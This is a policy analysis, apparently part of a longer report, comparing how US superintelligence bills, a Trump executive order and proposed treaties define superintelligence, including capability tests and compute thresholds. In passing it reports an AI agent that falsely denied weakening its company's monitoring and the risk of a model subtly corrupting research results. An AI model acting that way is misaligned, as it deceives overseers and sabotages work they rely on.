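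It is also unclear what evaluators would learn in 60 to 90 days. Outside testing can correct a company's own results. When Sequitur Research tested GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities in biology, it found large improvements, while some of OpenAI's own tests had shown a slight decline. But OpenAI's account of the same model also describes a danger that could remain after any such wait. A model might subtly corrupt training data or research results, and both automated checks and human review might miss the damage. In three months, evaluators could repeat important experiments without the model's help and compare the results. The extra time would be much less useful if they couldn't do the experiments themselves.

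## How do laws, proposed bans and treaties define superintelligence?

A law banning superintelligence has to define it, because people could go to prison for building it. A company's safety framework can do without a definition. Two bills in the US Congress include one. The first, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the government study whether AI could become superintelligent. The second, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently. Each bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. President Trump has also ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

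### S. 2938 requires three traits together

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of these traits, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
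- It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making and learning.
- It can potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

Requiring all three seems to make the definition narrow. A system that answered every question better than any expert but never acted on its own would lack autonomy. But programmers can often turn a chatbot into an agent by giving it tools and running it in a loop, so the system might still qualify as easy to modify. The bill doesn't define "easily", which presumably covers a weekend of programming but might not cover three months of retraining.

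The words "potentially" and "plausibly" also make the self-modification trait easier to satisfy than it looks. Almost any system that can write AI software could potentially change its own, and it would be hard to prove that no such change could plausibly weaken oversight. The clause ends by mentioning "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". It is unclear whether this is a further condition or just a description of such systems. If it is a condition, someone would have to show that a system is dangerous before calling it a superintelligence.

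These uncertainties matter little in S. 2938, because it doesn't penalise anyone for building a superintelligence. Its duties apply to developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train a system. They would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would advise Congress on whether AI could reach superintelligence and propose ways to prevent or manage that, possibly including nationalisation. Officials can describe a system as a borderline case in such advice, whereas a judge in a criminal trial would have to decide whether it was a superintelligence.

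### The Sanders–Casar ban covers capability or power

Sanders and Casar's bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would make it illegal to develop or deploy a system that passes either of two tests. One is how its cognitive performance compares with that of humans, and the other is whether it could disempower humanity.

The wording of both tests changed during September 2026. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar published *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their plan. They introduced the bill on 23 September with a new press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

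| | S. 2938 | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance compared with humans | Matches or exceeds | Matches or exceeds | Exceeds |
| Breadth | Most domains or tasks | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Further traits required | Autonomy and potential self-modification | None | None |
| Alternative test | None | Could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Could destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government |
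| Effect | Study and advice | Ban | Ban |

The bill almost certainly uses the later wording. Its full text was not yet public when Sanders announced the plan, according to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Associated Press, which later received the finished bill, reported that it covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, published by the Los Angeles Times). *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) likewise describes the bill's text as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. "Match or exceed" may never have been a settled choice. On the same day as the summary, Sanders's Senate office announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the ban would apply to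 systems that "surpass human intelligence".

Dropping "undermining" also matters, because a program that spread false rumours about election results might undermine a government but would not come close to overthrowing it.

### Would a median-level system be illegal?

Suppose a company builds a system that performs exactly as well as the median adult at every cognitive task. It would count as an AGI at best on most of the scales described earlier. Whether it would count as a superintelligence under the bills depends on a few words in their definitions. The table compares it with two other invented systems, assuming that "human performance" means the median adult's performance.

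| System | S. 2938 | "Match or exceed" | "Exceeds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals the median adult at every task | Yes, if it might modify itself to escape control | Yes | No |
| Slightly better than the median adult at 60% of tasks, useless at the rest | Only if it also has the other two traits | Yes | Yes |
| Superhuman only at hacking and biology, but able to disempower humanity | No | Yes | Yes |

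The median-level system has the autonomy that S. 2938 requires, since an ordinary adult can hold down a job for years. Under the summary of 3 September, a system only has to match people to count as superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence would also ban AGI. The later wording would allow the median-level system, because it doesn't exceed the median person, but would ban the patchy system in the second row, even though most employers would find that system less useful.

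The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" therefore raises the threshold only slightly. A company could break the law by making the median-level system a little better at just over half of its tasks. Testers might not be able to detect the difference. If they compared the median-level system with people in 101 domains, and measurement errors were equally likely to favour either side, the system would appear to exceed people in most domains half the time.

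The failure to specify whose performance counts as "human performance" matters much more. If it means the performance of the best person in each domain, neither of the first two systems is a superintelligence under any of the three texts. If it means the median adult's, the ban might cover products already on sale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 very probably knows more than the median adult about most academic subjects, so a prosecutor could list 100 of those subjects as the relevant domains. The company's lawyers could reply with 100 jobs, many of which no AI can do. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* predicts that the law wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Sanders and Casar probably intend that, but the published definition doesn't make it clear.

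### The case for banning human-level systems too

Drafters have good reasons to write "match or exceed". A ban that covers only systems that exceed humans might apply too late, because such a system would already exist. Including human-level systems leaves a margin for testing errors and for rapid improvement afterwards. If Holden Karnofsky is right that human-level systems would be dangerous in large numbers, it also makes little sense to wait until a single copy is smarter than a person.

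Such a ban would also stop AI that many people want, such as a system that could do the work of an average nurse or accountant. It could rule out Google DeepMind's plan to have human-level AI help research how to make later systems safe. Many people who support a ban on superintelligence might not support a ban on AGI. Legislators who want to ban both should say so in the bill's title and defend the wider ban, rather than widen it through one word in a definition.

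### Power and precursor abilities

The bill comes closest to describing the danger in its test of whether a system could disempower humanity. That test would cover a system that was brilliant at hacking and biology but mediocre at everything else, which a definition based on breadth would miss. The bill would not cover a system that wrote better novels and proofs than anyone but couldn't threaten a government, unless it also exceeded people in most domains.

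Nobody can run this test directly, but testers could measure a system's skill at hacking, persuasion or designing viruses and estimate whether those skills would be enough. The answer also depends on the rest of the world. If every power station had much better security by 2030, a system that was illegal in 2027 might become legal without any change to its software. The number of copies matters too. One median-level system couldn't overthrow the federal government, but a million copies might have a better chance, and it is unclear whether a court would treat them as one system.

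The bill seems to address some of these problems by acting on earlier signs of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign. The 23 September release mentions federal supervision while dangerous capabilities are removed, which suggests that a company might be able to fix a system instead of destroying it.

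Inspectors can test for precursors much more easily than for power over humanity, but some precursors are already common. A strict ban on systems that can deceive humans would cover an agent OpenAI described in October, which falsely denied having weakened the company's monitoring. It would also cover most language models, because almost any system that can write a persuasive story could write a persuasive lie. To avoid this, the ban would need a threshold, such as a limit on how often a system deceives its users without being asked to.

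### The executive order that calls all AI "Super Intelligence"

Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) on 29 September. It is number 14434, according to Mills (2026) in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence*. The order directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the text printed in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Agencies don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants.

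The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, so the two terms cover the same systems. That chapter comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Trump's January 2025 order on AI uses the same section to define AI (Federal Register, 2025). S. 2938 defines ordinary AI in very similar words, as technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, which includes a spam filter.

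MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump wants the change because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". This stated reason is unrelated to whether AI outperforms humans. The White House added that the new name better conveys what today's systems can do.

The new name was already making political debate harder to follow a week before Trump signed the order. Trump announced the change at the United Nations on 22 September and promised to encourage superintelligence. Casar responded the next day by warning that superintelligence could kill countless people. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Trump was apparently unaware of the term's specific meaning. If so, Trump was promising to encourage AI in general, but Casar responded as if he had promised to build the systems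 that Casar's bill would ban.

If the Sanders–Casar bill passed, the renaming wouldn't make spam filters illegal, because the bill has its own definition and the order gives way to other laws. The new name could still make official documents confusing, since an agency might have to explain that its "Super Intelligence" is nowhere near artificial superintelligence.

A change to the statute could have larger effects. The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the abilities of frontier systems. He must submit the proposal to the president but doesn't have to publish it. In it, he must assess whether the new definition should replace the existing definition of AI and list any changes needed in other laws. If Congress replaced the old definition with one that covered only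 the most capable systems, a law that regulates AI in general might no longer apply to a simple program that screens job applicants. Adding a separate category instead would avoid this.

### Limits on computing power

Both bills avoid some of these difficulties by regulating the amount of computation used in training. S. 2938 sets its threshold at more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Stan's account of its official summary, the Sanders–Casar bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Neither bill treats reaching its threshold as proof of superintelligence.

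An inspector can estimate the number before training starts:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and training uses 40% of that capacity:

| Number of chips | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
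| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

A company with 100,000 such chips could work out on the first morning that it would reach the lower limit on the third day. A capability test can't give that warning, because a company can't know whether a system exceeds humans in most domains until it has built at least part of it, and the system might underperform in the test. Advance warning also makes a computing limit fairer to enforce. Tom's Guide reports that under the Sanders–Casar bill, company decision-makers who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison. It is much easier to show that someone knowingly passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations than that they knowingly risked building a superintelligence.

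The number of operations is a poor measure of what a system can do, however. A weather model could need 10<sup>26</sup> operations without being dangerous. As algorithms improve, a dangerous system could also need fewer operations each year. If efficiency doubled annually, a system that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in five years, which is below both limits. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but Congress would have to approve it by resolution before it took effect. The bill also includes a request for the department to produce a long-term plan that accounts for improving algorithms, so Hawley and Blumenthal evidently expect the number to go out of date.

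A training limit also doesn't restrict how a company uses a system afterwards, including how many copies it runs and for how long. And a small model can learn from a large one's answers with far fewer operations, although someone would have to train the large model first.

When a law applies also matters. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises S. 2938 for requiring disclosure before deployment but recommends requiring it before training and internal use as well. The bill defines "deploy" as giving people outside the company access, so a superintelligence used only for the company's own research would not count as deployed. The bill may be slightly stronger than MIRI suggests, because a company that takes steps to start a large training run counts as a covered developer, and the Secretary can request information from it. But the bill doesn't require the company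 to announce the run, so the Secretary might not know to ask.

In March, Sanders had proposed an even simpler trigger based on construction. The draft bill from his Senate office (2026) would stop the building of new AI data centres, which it defines by physical features such as buildings, equipment and server racks. An inspector could enforce this without knowing anything about AI. The bill would also stop a new data centre that only ran customer-service chatbots, but companies could still train stronger systems in existing ones.

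### Treaties and the conditions for lifting a ban

A ban in one country wouldn't stop companies in another, so the Sanders–Casar bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, supported by export controls. Sanders compares such agreements with the nuclear treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. MIRI wants Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to address how the United States could verify that nobody is building a superintelligence abroad.

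MIRI's draft international agreement sets limits on computing power instead of using a test of capability. That choice makes more sense for a treaty than for a national law. To test a system's abilities, foreign inspectors would need access to it, and its owners would fear that they might steal it. Counting chips and measuring a data centre's electricity use reveal much less about the system. Governments that distrust each other are also more likely to agree on whether a building contains 10,000 chips than on whether a model is better than humans at most things. Hidden data centres would still be a problem. The limit would also need to fall as algorithms improved, so governments would have to renegotiate it or give an international body the power to lower it.

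The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which Sanders's draft bill on data centres quotes, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Sanders–Casar ban, by contrast, would be permanent, so superintelligence would stay illegal until Congress changed the law, even if every scientist considered it safe.

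The Statement's conditions work well as a political demand because people who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive can all sign the Statement. A statute would also have to specify who counts as a scientist, how many scientists make a consensus, and how to measure public support. A vote in Congress could show public support, but a company might spend years in court disputing whether scientists had reached a consensus.

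### A name for the danger or a rule for inspectors

Road traffic law combines a broad standard with a measurable limit. A ban on dangerous driving directly covers what people want to prevent, but a court usually has to judge afterwards whether the driving was dangerous. A speed limit is cruder, since some people can drive safely above it and others are dangerous below it, but every driver can check the speedometer. Under a law against superintelligence, regulators could likewise use computing power to decide whom to inspect, then use tests of hacking, deception or self-improvement to decide what to do next. A broad definition would then mainly guide how they updated those rules.

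The Sanders–Casar bill partly works this way. During its pause, courts would rarely have to decide what counts as a superintelligence, because anyone trying to build one with current methods would almost certainly exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations first. After the pause, companies would need a federal charter, and the new department would review their plans before development and approve each system before public release. The department could set more precise tests than Congress has. But a company that passed them all might still worry about prosecution under the broader definition, unless the law made the department's approval a defence.
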